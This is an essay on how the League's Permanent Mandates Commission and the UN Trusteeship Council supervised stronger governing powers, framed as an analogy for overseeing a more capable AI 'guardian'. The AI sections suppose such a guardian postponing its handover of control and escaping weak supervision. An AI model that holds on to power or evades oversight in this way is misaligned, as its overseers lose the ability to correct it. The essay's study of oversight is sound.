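# International supervision of mandates and trusteeships, and oversight of a more capable AI guardian

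## Governing in trust: the two systems and the question they raise for AI

Under the mandates system and the trusteeship system that succeeded it, one state governed a territory it did not own and answered to an international body for its conduct there. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded, ran the mandates system from 1920. The United Nations replaced it with trusteeship after the Second World War, and trusteeship lasted until the final territory, the Pacific islands of Palau, became independent in 1994. In both periods the supervising body was far weaker than the governments it supervised, which included Britain and France. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now imagine people in a comparable position, where an AI system more capable than they are holds power over their affairs for their benefit. The history of the two systems offers some evidence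 on whether a weak supervisor can end such an arrangement.

### Mandates instead of annexation

When the peace conference opened in Paris in January 1919, Allied troops held Germany's colonies in Africa and the Pacific and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire. The Allied leaders quickly agreed that Germany should not get its colonies back. According to the State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held in M. Pichon's Room* (1919), the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, then set out the alternatives. The leaders broadly accepted that the League could not administer distant territories itself. A single state could govern them as the League's trustee, or "mandatory", under conditions that protected the inhabitants and kept trade open to all League members, or the conquerors could annex what they had taken.

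Lloyd George had no objection to mandates for Britain, since he thought the conditions differed little from how Britain already ran its colonies. The Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire whose soldiers had captured much of the territory, objected. William Hughes of Australia pointed out that New Guinea lay only 82 miles from the Australian mainland, and argued that any strong power in control of it would control Australia. Jan Smuts claimed South West Africa, today's Namibia, for South Africa. He described it as a desert fit only for ranching, which nobody could develop except from South Africa. Speaking for New Zealand, Lloyd George added that it might not want to pay to govern Samoa as a mere mandatory.

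The main opponent of annexation was the American president, Woodrow Wilson. *International Institutions and the Colonial Origins of Law and Development*, by the legal scholar Anghie, summarises his objection that annexation would contradict the principles of freedom and democracy for which the Allies had ostensibly fought. On 30 January, according to the State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held at Mr. Pichon's Room* (1919), Lloyd George offered a draft that applied mandates to all the conquered territories but sorted them into three classes. The third class was for places that "formed almost a part of the organization of an adjoining power", which fairly described the territories the Dominions wanted. Lloyd George explained that the Dominions accepted the draft as a compromise because they thought it would be a catastrophe for the conference to break up without a decision.

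Wilson told the same meeting that handing a people over permanently, with no say in their future, would violate self-determination. But he did not picture a supervisor that could overrule the great powers. He guessed that three negative votes would block the League's executive from acting, which would mean nobody could impose harmful conditions on a mandatory.

The idea of mandates came largely from Smuts, who published a plan for the League in December 1918. The League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945) recounts that Smuts meant mandates for the territories of the collapsed European and Near Eastern empires and left out the German colonies, whose inhabitants he called "barbarians" incapable of governing themselves. Wilson extended the idea to those colonies. Smuts also gave the clearest reason why the League should supervise and not govern. Wherever several nations had tried to administer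 a people jointly, he wrote, the result was "paralysis tempered by intrigue". The League had no trained officials who would work loyally together, whereas certain states had long experience and suitable staff. On this reasoning, the League should give the work to a state because the state was better at it, and then supervise how the state did it.

### Article 22 and the three classes

The compromise became Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. The first of the article's nine paragraphs states that the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" form "a sacred trust of civilisation", and that the Covenant should contain "securities for the performance of this trust". The second assigns the "tutelage" of these peoples to "advanced nations" willing to accept it, acting on the League's behalf. The next four describe how mandates should vary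 with the territory. The last three set up the supervision. Each mandatory had to send the League's Council an annual report, the Council was to define the mandatory's powers where League members had not already agreed on them, and a permanent commission was to examine the reports and advise the Council.

The variation produced three classes of mandate, which officials soon labelled A, B and C.

- **Class A** covered former Ottoman lands whose independence the Covenant provisionally recognised, subject to "administrative advice and assistance" until they could stand alone. France held Syria and Lebanon on these terms, with a duty to help them develop as independent states.
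- **Class B** covered most of Germany's African colonies. Here the mandatory governed outright, under conditions such as the suppression of the slave trade, limits on forced labour, protection of land rights and equal trading access for League members. Britain governed Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania, in this way.
- **Class C** covered South West Africa and the Pacific islands. The mandatory could rule them under its own laws "as integral portions of its territory", provided that it respected safeguards for the inhabitants. South Africa received South West Africa, the territory that Smuts had asked to annex.

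Class C was therefore close to annexation in daily practice, though the mandatory still had to report to the League every year. Class A was the only class for which Article 22 required anyone to weigh the inhabitants' wishes in choosing the mandatory.

The nine paragraphs of Article 22 set no date for the end of a mandate, no test of readiness for independence and no procedure for dismissing a mandatory. The League of Nations later reasoned that tutelage could not last indefinitely, since its purpose was to make itself unnecessary. Anghie also reads the words "not yet" as implying that tutelage was temporary, but adds that the future of the African and Pacific peoples remained uncertain. Lawyers took the article to promise these peoples "self-government", a term broad enough to suggest progress towards statehood without committing anyone to it.

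The Allied powers' Supreme Council, not the League, chose the mandatories. It shared out the German colonies in May 1919 and the Ottoman lands in April 1920, and gave most of them to its own members and the British Dominions. The same powers then drafted the terms of most of the mandates, which the League's Council adopted with slight changes. The class C mandates took effect in December 1920, the class B mandates in July 1922, and the class A mandates for Syria and Palestine in September 1923. Iraq, also in class A, had a treaty with Britain instead of the usual charter.

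### Trusteeship under the United Nations

According to the United Nations yearbook, twelve territories were still under mandate in 1945. The founders of the United Nations wrote a successor system into its Charter that year. Under Chapter XII, a mandated territory became a trust territory only through a separate agreement, and the state holding the mandate had to consent to its terms.

Most mandatories did consent. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Fourth Committee* (1946) list the first eight trusteeship agreements, which the Assembly approved on 13 December 1946. The agreements named Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and Britain as "administering authorities", the new term for mandatories. Two more former mandates followed, Nauru and the Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan. Palestine never entered the system, and South Africa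 declined to bring in South West Africa even after the UN General Assembly (1946) rejected its request to absorb the territory and asked for a trusteeship agreement instead. The eleventh and last trust territory, Italian Somaliland, had never been a mandate but qualified as land detached from an enemy state of the Second World War. These eleven territories were a small part of the colonial world. According to the United Nations (2020), some 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when the UN was founded.

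The largest change from the League's system was the stated goal. Article 76 of the Charter commits the system to the "progressive development towards self-government or independence" of every trust territory, whereas the Covenant had mentioned independence only for class A mandates. An administering authority that signed a trusteeship agreement was in effect promising to work towards its own departure. It still had considerable discretion, because self-government could fall short of independence, the choice between them was to suit "the particular circumstances of each territory" as well as the freely expressed wishes of its people, and the Charter set no deadline.

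### Guardian, ward and supervisor

The officials who ran these systems borrowed their vocabulary from family law. The League of Nations said mandatories were to act like "guardians in civil law" in the interests of "their wards". The usage was older than the League, as the American president had called the people of the Philippines "the wards of the nation" in 1900. It was also self-serving, since it cast whole societies as children and their conquerors as the responsible adults. The terms are still useful for naming the roles in the arrangement. The *guardian* is the party that holds power over others and claims to use it for their benefit. The *ward* is the people under that power. The *supervisor* reviews the guardian's conduct without governing in its place. The League's supervisor was the Permanent Mandates Commission, the expert body that Article 22 provided for, and the United Nations'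 supervisor was the Trusteeship Council.

In law the supervising organisation stood above the guardian. A mandatory governed in the League's name and could not alter the terms of its mandate without the Council's consent. The supervisors also had expertise, since the Commission, as Anghie notes, consisted essentially of specialists in colonial administration. But they had no troops, no budget for enforcement and no administration of their own in the territories, while the guardian had the soldiers, the police, the courts and the tax collectors. If the guardian disregarded a criticism, the supervisor had nobody in the territory who could carry out a different policy.

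The Commission could only advise. It had nine members at first and ten from 1927, most of them from states without mandates. The League of Nations states that the Commission could neither bind a mandatory nor send one a recommendation directly. Its conclusions became final only when the Council approved them, and Britain and France had permanent seats on the Council. The Council invited mandatories without a seat to every discussion of their territories.

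The United Nations Charter made the guardians members of the body that supervised them. Under Chapter XIII, states that administered trust territories made up half of the Trusteeship Council, and decisions needed a majority of those voting. When every member was present, the administering states could block any decision by voting together. They were a small minority in the General Assembly, which stood above the Council and gave the UN's supervisors a source of pressure that the League's had lacked. However, the Security Council took the Assembly's place for any territory that its trusteeship agreement designated as "strategic". The United States governed its Pacific islands on that basis and had a veto in the Security Council.

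Both supervisors thus worked mainly with information and argument. They read the guardian's reports and received petitions from inhabitants. The United Nations also sent missions to the territories at times agreed with the guardian.

### The idea of an AI guardian

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system, more capable than people, to which people entrust power over human affairs for their own benefit. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?*, a short and openly speculative essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the future of AI, describes a version of this idea. It argues that two common analogies for a very powerful system, an oracle that answers questions and a genie that carries out orders, are too compliant with malicious or badly informed requests. It favours the analogy of a parent, with humanity as the child.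 People would hand over some power to systems that make better decisions than they do, keep "crucial agency" for themselves, and gain more of it as civilisation matures. This closely resembles Article 22, under which a more capable party also takes charge of a less capable one, promises to put its interests first, and expects to give back control in time.

The essay ends by appealing to a future superintelligence to be a good parent, but it describes no one who would check whether it was. Colonial powers made the same kind of promise in the Berlin Act of 1885, when they undertook to care for the "moral and material well-being" of Africans. The League of Nations observed that no higher authority existed to hear complaints that they had failed to do so. The case for supervising a more capable guardian is much the same for an AI system as it was for an empire. Skill at governing does not prove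 good intentions, and a guardian that alone decides when its wards are ready can postpone that decision indefinitely. Supervisors of an AI guardian might also be unable to follow its reasoning at all, a difficulty the Mandates Commission did not face.

Researchers already work on smaller versions of the problem. Work on *scalable oversight* tries to enable weaker supervisors, human or machine, to reliably judge and correct more capable AI systems. *Corrigibility* means that a system accepts correction, replacement or shutdown by those responsible for it. There seems to be no extended published comparison of this work with the history of mandates and trusteeship, so the comparison has to be judged on its merits as an analogy.

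The history is less encouraging than it can look. All eleven trust territories became independent or joined an independent neighbour, and the United Nations has described the Trusteeship Council as a "victim" of its own success. But a guardian may leave because it has tired of the expense, lost a war, or found that its wards have made the territory ungovernable, and the supervisor need not have made any difference in any of those cases. The harder question is whether supervision by a weaker party has ever forced out a guardian that wanted to stay. To show that it has, we would need a guardian that resisted leaving and left sooner than it would have without the supervisor's action.

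## What the supervisors could find out

A supervisor with no staff in a territory can judge a guardian only on the information that reaches it. Under the League of Nations, the guardian supplied or forwarded most of that information. The United Nations added two sources by letting inhabitants write to it directly and by sending its own missions to the territories. People in some territories wrote so often that the Trusteeship Council could not read what they sent.

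### The annual report

League supervision centred on the annual report that each mandatory sent to Geneva. The Permanent Mandates Commission had drawn up a questionnaire to guide these reports, but the mandatories did not always follow it. The Commission discussed France's report on Syria and Lebanon with Robert de Caix at two meetings, on 30 and 31 October 1924 (League of Nations, 1924). De Caix was France's "accredited representative", the official whom a mandatory sent to explain its report and answer questions. He promised that the next year's report would follow the questionnaire and that France would address it to the League's Council, as the League had recommended to all mandatories.

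The Commission then wrote its observations for the Council, which opened with the form of the report rather than conditions in Syria. It noted de Caix's promise and hoped that the next report would come with the documents that Article 17 of the mandate called for. A year after the mandate took effect, the Commission was still asking France to report in the standard way.

De Caix had been secretary-general of the French High Commission, the administration that governed the two territories. He knew far more about them than his questioners did, but he had helped to run the government whose record he was explaining. It was normal for an official of the administration under review to appear. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Ninth Session* (1926) show that Lieutenant-Colonel Symes, the chief secretary of the Palestine administration, attended when the Commission considered the Palestine report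 for 1925.

In July 1923, the members prepared by going through the reports on French Cameroon and French Togoland in private before they examined any report with a representative present (League of Nations, 1923). Their questions could also be quite specific. The *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session* (League of Nations, 1928) list the use of Arabic in Kurdish schools among the topics raised by Iraq's report for 1927. But that discussion took place in November 1928, between ten months and almost two years after the events the report covered.

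The hearing put some pressure on the guardian, since its official had to answer specialists and the League published the minutes. The reports were harder to obtain. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930) state that the League Secretariat had by then published only those for 1924. More seriously, the Commission's members could not travel to a territory to check an answer. William Wedgwood Benn, a British member of parliament who wanted stronger supervision, said in a debate (Hansard, 1926) that the Commission had "no local machinery by which it can gather information for itself". The Commission could question a representative about an apparent gap or a contradiction in the report, but it would probably miss an omission that left no trace there.

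Some officials thought the Commission was easy to mislead. The historian Susan Pedersen cites Bernard Bourdillon, a senior British official in Iraq in the 1920s, who recalled in 1945 that it was easy to "hoodwink". We can't tell from one man's memory, many years later, how often anyone did so, but Britain was certainly careful about what the Commission heard about Iraq.

### Petitions and the dispute of 1926

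The Covenant did not mention petitions. The League's Council introduced them on 31 January 1923 to make its supervision more effective, according to the International Court of Justice's 1956 opinion *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South West Africa*. Inhabitants had to send their petitions through the mandatory, which forwarded them with its comments.

Asking the mandatory for comments made sense because it held the records that might confirm or refute a complaint. But petitioners also had to submit their complaints to the government they were complaining about. That government then gave the Commission its answer, and the petitioners could not appear to dispute it.

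The Commission itself found this unsatisfactory. The International Court of Justice recounts that members thought a hearing would in some cases be useful, "if not indispensable", to decide whether a petition was well founded. In 1926 they put the matter to the Council without making a definite recommendation. They also proposed a much longer questionnaire. Critics said it contained 230 questions, but Benn replied that they could only reach that figure by counting every question mark.

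The questions he read out to the House of Commons covered matters on which a colonial government's interests were likely to conflict with those of its subjects. Did the government force people to work if they had not paid their taxes? Did the law allow corporal punishment, forced residence and deportation? What wages did workers earn, how long did they work, and how could employers discipline them? How much of the land was native land, and what protected customary rights to it? A guardian writing a general account of the year could leave such things out without drawing attention to them, but the omission would have been obvious if it had left a direct question unanswered.

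The great powers objected at once. According to *Mandate Problems*, a newspaper report from Geneva, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, attacked the "inquisitorial" questions at a meeting of the League's Council on 3 September. He said that authority over the mandated territories seemed to be passing from the mandatory governments to the Commission. Aristide Briand of France supported him and warned that people would abuse an unlimited right to present petitions orally. The Council then asked the League's secretary-general to obtain the mandatories' opinions, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported, so it was consulting the supervised governments about how closely the Commission should supervise them.

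Britain replied that hearings were "dangerous and useless" and that written petitions and brief questionnaires were enough, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. The Evening Post's *League Questionnaire* (1926) reported that South Africa and New Zealand fully endorsed the British position. Australia took a harder line on the questions, denying that any League body was competent to interfere in actual administration, according to the Press Association's *Mandates Commission*.

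The other mandatories were milder about the questionnaire. Benn quoted Japan as finding it somewhat too detailed and France as thinking it unnecessary but having no objection in principle. Belgium even argued that the Commission needed wide discretion over what to ask if it was to help the Council effectively. But every mandatory opposed hearings.

Their case rested on more than a wish to hide something. One speaker who answered Benn in the Commons argued that a territory needs a single, visible executive. If the Commission heard petitioners, he said, it would put the governor in the position of an accused man, and the inhabitants would conclude that real power lay in Geneva. He added that an ill-disposed state could pay agents to stir up petitions and cause trouble for a rival. He relied heavily on the prejudice that "Oriental or African peoples" could not understand divided authority, but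 his worry about false or sponsored complaints did not depend on it.

*The Times*'s correspondent in Geneva had suggested a compromise in which a single member of the Commission could interview a petitioner. This would have been much less like a trial, and Benn told the Commons that Frederick Lugard, the Commission's British member, agreed with the suggestion. The International Court of Justice later added that hearings are in the guardian's interest too, because a supervisor that cannot test a petition by questioning the petitioner may end up believing a false one.

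The Council still decided on 7 March 1927 that there was "no occasion" to modify the procedure. Hansard (1927) records a British minister repeating that wording to parliament in May. The member who reported to the Council on the matter left room for an exceptional procedure if the usual means could not produce the necessary information, but the Commission never heard a petitioner. The Court thought the Council could lawfully have authorised hearings at any time, so the guardians' opposition, not the Covenant, prevented them.

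The British government told parliament, in an answer about the questionnaire (Hansard, 1926), that it would keep sending detailed reports and any additional information the Commission required. This was a real commitment, but it helped only where the Commission's members already knew what to ask for.

### Direct petitions under the United Nations

Article 87 of the UN Charter allowed the Trusteeship Council to consider the guardians' reports, to accept petitions and examine them "in consultation with the administering authority", to arrange periodic visits "at times agreed upon" with that authority, and to take other actions within the terms of the trusteeship agreements. The guardian therefore had a recognised part in examining petitions and scheduling visits.

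Annual reports worked much as they had in Geneva. The administering authority answered a questionnaire and sent a "special representative", whom members of the Council questioned, usually over several meetings. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956) allowed the Council to alter the questionnaire at its own discretion, which settled an argument from 1926.

For nine of the eleven territories, the Council still examined each report about a year after the end of the period it covered, according to *Article 87*, a chapter in the United Nations' record of its own practice. In 1954 the Council invited the guardians to consider sending written updates about a month before each session. Several members pointed to practical difficulties, and one feared that the update would distract from the report.

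The UN's staff also began to collect the evidence on each territory in one paper. It set out the main facts from the guardian's report and from petitions, the findings of any recent visiting mission, the Council's earlier recommendations, and what the guardian said it had done about them. This helped members see where a guardian had not acted on a recommendation, although they still relied largely on the guardian's own account of its progress.

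The rules on petitions differed much more from the League's. Anyone, inside or outside a trust territory, could write directly to the UN's secretary-general. If petitioners went through the administering authority instead, it had to pass the petition on promptly. The authority had three months to send written observations on petitions that the Council examined individually. A Standing Committee on Petitions, with three members from administering states and three from other states, then studied each case and recommended a response. Petitioners could also ask to speak to the Council in person.

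The Council still normally refused petitions against the judgments of competent courts, or about disputes that such courts could decide. It could consider a complaint that a law violated the Charter or the trusteeship agreement, regardless of what the local courts had decided. But someone who complained of an unfair conviction generally had to accept the verdict of the guardian's own judges.

The supervisors learned things from these petitions that a guardian had little reason to emphasise. At the Council's first session, chiefs and other representatives of Western Samoa petitioned for self-government. The Council sent a mission to investigate and considered the petition at its next session, along with the mission's report. The UN also received seven early petitions to unite the Ewe people, who were divided by the border between British and French Togoland, under one administration. The Council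 heard their representative in person, which the League had never done for anyone. It also heard the Meru people of Tanganyika about a land dispute with the British administration.

Hearings nevertheless depended on a majority in a Council where administering states held half the seats. The United Nations' *Article 87* records that the Council granted six requests for hearings and refused eight at its four regular sessions in 1955 and 1956. The following volume of *Article 87* records that it granted eleven of fifteen from 1957 to 1959. Petitioners whom the Council turned away could try the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with trusteeship and had accepted every request it received up to 1954.

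### Visiting missions

The UN sent a mission each year to one of three regions, East Africa, West Africa or the Pacific, so a territory could expect a visit about every three years. The Council chose four of its member states, two that administered territories and two that did not, and each nominated one person. The missions that toured the two Cameroons in 1955 had members from Haiti, Belgium, China and the United States. Most mission members were diplomats from national delegations, but the rules made them responsible only to the Council while they travelled, and the UN paid their expenses.

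Visiting missions let inhabitants speak to the supervisors without travelling to New York. When a mission toured West Africa in 1949, people in four territories handed it 275 petitions. Mission members could also compare what officials told them with what they saw in schools and villages, and they could disagree with the guardian publicly, as the 1954 mission to Tanganyika did over the pace of political change.

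The missions had little time, however. The 1955 mission spent 32 days in French Cameroon and 17 in British Cameroon, and the 1956 mission to the Pacific had 35 days for New Guinea and 13 for Western Samoa. Local officials assisted the missions throughout their stay, and the guardian knew when they would come because it had agreed to the dates. The rules also required a mission to give the local authority a copy of every petition it accepted. This allowed the authority to reply, but it must have made some people more cautious about what they put in writing.

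The Council also could not easily send investigators when something urgent happened. Its rules allowed special inquiries only with the guardian's agreement, and it appointed none between 1955 and 1959. In 1955 the General Assembly requested a special mission on the future of Togoland, but France objected that Article 87 allowed only the regular visits. The Council avoided a confrontation by giving the study to the regular mission that was already due, and it obtained a special report that way. When the Council discussed the report, France maintained that it was not an administering authority directly concerned.

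The supervisors could not learn about some matters through any of these channels. The rules gave the Council no right to see a government's internal files and no say in which official would represent that government. They also didn't provide for an observer to stay in a territory between visits. The supervisors would learn of a guardian's private discussions about how long it meant to stay, or what to tell the UN, only if someone disclosed them.

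### More petitions than the Council could examine

A UN table shows how the number of petitions grew. From 1952 the Council separated petitions about specific grievances from those about general problems. The Standing Committee examined the specific petitions individually, and the Council took the general ones into account when it discussed the territory as a whole. The general category in the table also includes anonymous petitions.

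| Council session | Date | Examined individually | General or anonymous |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1st to 14th | 1947–54 | 1,668 | 261 |
| 15th | early 1955 | 215 | 21 |
| 16th | mid-1955 | 153 | 35 |
| 17th | early 1956 | 358 | 69 |
| 18th | mid-1956 | 230 | 22 |
| 19th | spring 1957 | 62 | 456 |
| 20th | mid-1957 | 102 | 8 |
| 21st | early 1958 | 201 | 6,845 |
| 22nd | mid-1958 | 21 | 11 |
| 23rd | early 1959 | 105 | about 4,430 |
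| 24th | mid-1959 | 841 | 114 |

The figures come from the United Nations. They count petitions that the Council dealt with, not those that arrived, so a low number can mean that a backlog was growing. The UN's volumes are also inconsistent on whether the 1,668 petitions include the 261 general petitions of the early years.

The number of petitions varied widely between territories. Of the 2,624 that the Council had examined individually by the summer of 1956, 704 concerned Italian Somaliland and 703 French Cameroon, while only eight concerned Western Samoa and ten New Guinea. To petition, people needed to know that the UN existed, find someone who could write, and believe that a letter was worth the risk, so the low count for New Guinea does not show that it had few grievances. In Cameroon and Somaliland, people had political parties to help them.

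The historian Meredith Terretta (2013) puts the number of petitions sent from the trust territories and South West Africa in the tens of thousands. She argues that African nationalists used the language of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, to press the case for self-determination. On this view, petitioning was a political campaign as well as a way of reporting abuses, which helps to explain why so many petitions resembled one another and why the Council found it easy to treat them as repetition. The mission to Togoland in 1955 received more than 200,000 communications, mostly slogans and statements for or against the political options on offer, and passed on fewer than 100 as petitions. It still learned something about the strength of opinion from the rest, but it could not treat each as a separate complaint.

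### The petitions from French Cameroon

In May 1955 violence broke out in French Cameroon between supporters of the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), the territory's main nationalist party, and the authorities. Petitioners gave the UN their version within days. The United Nations' *Petition from the Delegation of the Ecole des Cadres* (1955), a letter of 1 June from the party's training school, accuses Roland Pré, the French governor, of waging a needless war on unarmed people since 22 May. In August a group who had fled also wrote to the UN, giving an address across the border in British Cameroon. The secretary-general circulated their letter, the United Nations' *Petition from Refugees in the Bush Concerning the Cameroons under French Administration* (1955), less than three weeks later.

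Under the League, such letters would have had to pass through the French administration. Now an accusation against the administration reached the supervisors within weeks, while the annual report for 1955 would not come before them until well into 1956 or later. The letters were partisan, so the Council needed some way to test them, and the visiting mission due that autumn was the obvious opportunity.

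Some petitioners expected France to prepare for the mission's visit. One letter that the United Nations circulated claims that the government was setting up new local councils and appointing a few African chiefs and committee chairmen "to deceive or divert the attention" of the mission. A reform made shortly before an inspection may be genuine, but visitors who stayed for a month would have struggled to tell whether it was.

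France had meanwhile dissolved the UPC by a decree of 13 July 1955. When the mission arrived in the autumn, it declined to receive communications that came through the dissolved organisations. It received too many others to look at individually, but took some account of their contents in its report. The rejected letters went on to New York, mostly in large packages. In all, about 35,000 communications had yet to be classified.

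The Council gave the job to a committee of two members, Australia and India. According to the United Nations, the committee found 629 communications with specific personal complaints, and the Council examined 506 of these individually under its full procedure. That was fewer than one in sixty of all the communications. The Council counted most of the others as comments on general problems. It dealt with letters about the violence of April and May 1955 by reaffirming a resolution it had already adopted on similar petitions.

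In March 1957 the Council learned that about 4,500 more communications had arrived since the start of January. That summer it set up a temporary two-member committee to sort incoming communications, which it renewed a year at a time. By August 1959 the committee had processed 13,639 communications and provisionally put nearly 11,800 of them in the general category. It also reviewed 1,131 older pending petitions, 1,068 of them about French Cameroon. It left only 173 for individual examination and recommended that the Council reject 547 as inadmissible.

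The committee had to sort petitions in this way, and it tried to preserve their content. When many people wrote about the same incident, it compiled one document that quoted their words and listed their names. But a petition in the general category no longer led to a separate inquiry into what had happened to the person who sent it.

Even a petition that survived the sorting could go unexamined, because Article 87 required consultation with the guardian. France stated that it could not consider documents from a banned organisation or from people who claimed to belong to one. Britain, which had also stopped recognising the UPC in its part of Cameroon, announced in December 1957 that it would not comment on the party's petitions. The Standing Committee did not proceed without the guardians' comments. The United Nations reports that, for this reason, 82 petitions were still wholly unexamined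 in early 1958 and another 28 partly unexamined. The Council referred the problem to the General Assembly, but in mid-1959 another 59 petitions were in the same position.

The refusal also affected hearings. In 1956 three Cameroonian political organisations asked to address the Council, which turned them down by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The majority argued that France had declared the organisations illegal. Because the supervisors accepted this reason, a government could reduce what they heard from a party's supporters by banning the party.

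The number of petitions the Council "examined" may be a poor measure of how carefully it checked them. In mid-1959, its busiest session for individual petitions, it dealt with 841. The Soviet representative complained that it had adopted resolutions on more than 700 from French Cameroon without any real examination, because France had not cooperated. France answered that it had looked into the complaints and made a representative available. The Standing Committee's chairman insisted that his committee had followed the rules. It may well have done, since the rules did not require anyone to establish independently whether a petitioner was telling the truth.

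## What the supervisors could do when they disapproved

A supervisor that believed a guardian was governing badly could criticise the guardian publicly, rule on what its obligations meant, refuse consent to a change it wanted, or punish it. The Permanent Mandates Commission and the League's Council criticised guardians and interpreted their obligations for as long as the mandates system lasted. They could withhold consent only on the few matters that required it, and they never punished a guardian.

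### The Bondelswarts killings

The Commission's first serious test came from South West Africa. In May 1922 the Bondelswarts, an impoverished people in the dry south of the territory, defied the South African administration. They wanted it to recognise Jacobus Christian as their chief, and they objected to a dog tax that the administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, had introduced to push Africans into working for white farmers. Hofmeyr led about 400 men against them with machine guns, cannon and aeroplanes. Gordon (2022), in *High Treason*, puts the dead at more than 115 men, women and children among the Bondelswarts and two on the government's side.

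Jan Smuts, who had done much to devise the mandates system, was now South Africa's prime minister. Under pressure at home and abroad, he asked three members of a parliamentary commission to investigate. They concluded that the administration should have warned the Bondelswarts and called on them to surrender before bombing them, the New Zealand newspaper Dominion (1923) reported. One of the three dissented from the main findings, and Smuts sent the report to Geneva without endorsing it. He also sent Major Herbst, the territory's secretary, who had been deeply involved in the suppression. Herbst told the Mandates Commission that the report was biased and unreliable. The Commission repeatedly asked for the evidence behind the report but did not get it.

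When Herbst saw a draft of the Commission's conclusions, he asked to appear again. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) record him pleading that the Commission was there to collaborate with the administration and point out defects, "but not to criticise". He said that no self-respecting administrator could stay in office after such a censure, and that the white settlers already thought Hofmeyr too liberal. He suggested that the Commission say it had been unable to reach a conclusion. Herbst evidently expected an adverse report from Geneva to do some damage in South Africa.

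The members disagreed about how far to go. The Marquis Theodoli, the Italian chairman, wanted to establish the principle that in a mandated territory the interests of the natives came before those of the whites. Pierre Orts of Belgium replied that this principle was in neither the Covenant nor the mandate, and that South Africa could fairly ask where the Commission had found it. Frederick Lugard preferred to drop the detailed criticisms and rely on undisputed facts. Freire d'Andrade of Portugal objected that the Commission was passing judgment while complaining of insufficient evidence. Theodoli gave up the chair before the end, citing fatigue, and left a statement accusing the administration of "a policy of force rather than of persuasion".

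The majority's report was still severe. According to Gordon's *Performing South‑west African Expertise in Geneva*, it found that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that he could have prevented the rebellion by intervening in time, and that he had put it down with "excessive severity". The Commission also blamed him for commanding the troops in person, since this left the inhabitants with no higher official to appeal to. It attributed the trouble to the dog tax, to a vagrancy law that exposed Africans without enough livestock to arrest, and to rules that let whites, but not Africans, keep their own branding irons. The Council's resolution was milder. It emphasized the unsettled conditions left by German rule and the war, and deplored a lack of understanding "on both sides".

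South Africa's representative, Edgar Walton, dismissed the criticism as the work of inexperienced people and warned that it would make Africans harder to manage. Hofmeyr kept his post, and the following year he came to Geneva with maps and photograph albums. The Commission praised South Africa for being the first mandatory power to send its administrator. When members complained that his annual report was too short, he replied that his government had told him not to waste their time. Every later administrator appeared before the Commission at least once, so the affair improved its access to the people in charge. The criticism had little effect in the territory itself, according to *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, The Nation's review of Susan Pedersen's history of the mandates system.

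### The bombardment of Damascus

A larger crisis began in Syria three years later, in 1925, when the Druze, a religious community in the south, revolted. The revolt spread through the territory, and in October rebels entered Damascus. General Maurice Sarrail, the French high commissioner, ordered a bombardment that lasted nearly 24 hours and left much of the city in ruins.

The Commission met in Geneva that month, but the French report it was due to examine covered only the calmer period before the revolt. According to the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission, 7th Session* (1925), it postponed the discussion and told France's representative that it was following events with the greatest "interest" and "anxiety". It expected a special report from France at an extraordinary session in February 1926.

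Meanwhile, there was talk of taking Syria away from France. The newspaper report *Syrian Mandate* describes an envoy travelling to ask the League to transfer the mandate to another power, while Sarrail told a parliamentary commission in Paris that "a few shells" had ended the revolt. The American lawyer Quincy Wright also thought that France should lose the mandate. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that when the Commission met in Rome, it had a petition from Syrian and Palestinian Arabs demanding that France give up Syria.

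The Commission questioned Robert de Caix sharply in Rome but did not recommend anything of the kind. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926) summarises its criticisms. France had sent five high commissioners in about six years, an earlier governor had ruled the Druze heavy-handedly, and Sarrail had treated a delegation of Druze notables abruptly. The Commission also thought that tying Syria's currency to France's had hurt the population. Nearly all of these criticisms concerned the past, and the members expressed confidence in the new high commissioner, Henri de Jouvenel, and in France's promise to help the Syrians towards self-government. The Council accepted Austen Chamberlain's proposal to postpone its reply to the petition, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of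 Syrio-palestine Congress* (1926).

On 7 May, less than two months after the Commission's report appeared, French forces bombarded Damascus again. Members of the Commission confronted de Jouvenel with allegations that the attack had killed 600 people and destroyed 1,000 buildings. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that they also accused him of ignoring the Council's instructions by refusing to negotiate with the rebels, and his administration of censoring the Rome report. De Jouvenel reportedly satisfied them in private session. The Syrian delegation called his explanations "good comedy", according to the agency.

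The French government replaced Sarrail, but it had apparently decided to do so more than three months before the Commission's Rome session. *Ordeal of Damascus*, a newspaper report from the beginning of November 1925, already describes him as under orders to return to France. By then the foreign press had published eyewitness accounts of the bombardment, and these probably did more to end his career than anything said in Geneva. France remained in Syria for another two decades.

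### The Commission sides with New Zealand

In Western Samoa the Commission used its right of public comment against the wards. The Mau, a movement for Samoan self-government, had organised non-cooperation with the New Zealand administration. One of its leaders was Olaf Nelson, a wealthy trader of Swedish and Samoan descent. He reports in *Samoa at Geneva* that 7,982 of the territory's roughly 8,500 adult men signed the movement's petition to the League.

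The Commission considered the petition in June 1928, along with the report of a New Zealand royal commission. It heard Major-General George Richardson, who had governed Samoa from 1923 until that year. Nelson, who was in Geneva, asked to defend himself, but the Commission refused to see him, in keeping with its rule against hearing petitioners.

*Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* reprints the Commission's conclusions. The Commission found that no important charge against the administration had any substance, and that the administration had made every effort to improve health, education and farming. It said it could not "too strongly condemn" Nelson and his associates, who in its view had misled an impressionable people out of personal ambition. Its main regret about Richardson's government was that he had lacked sufficient means to enforce the law. It was glad to learn that his successor had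 them, and hoped for a policy "both firm and liberal".

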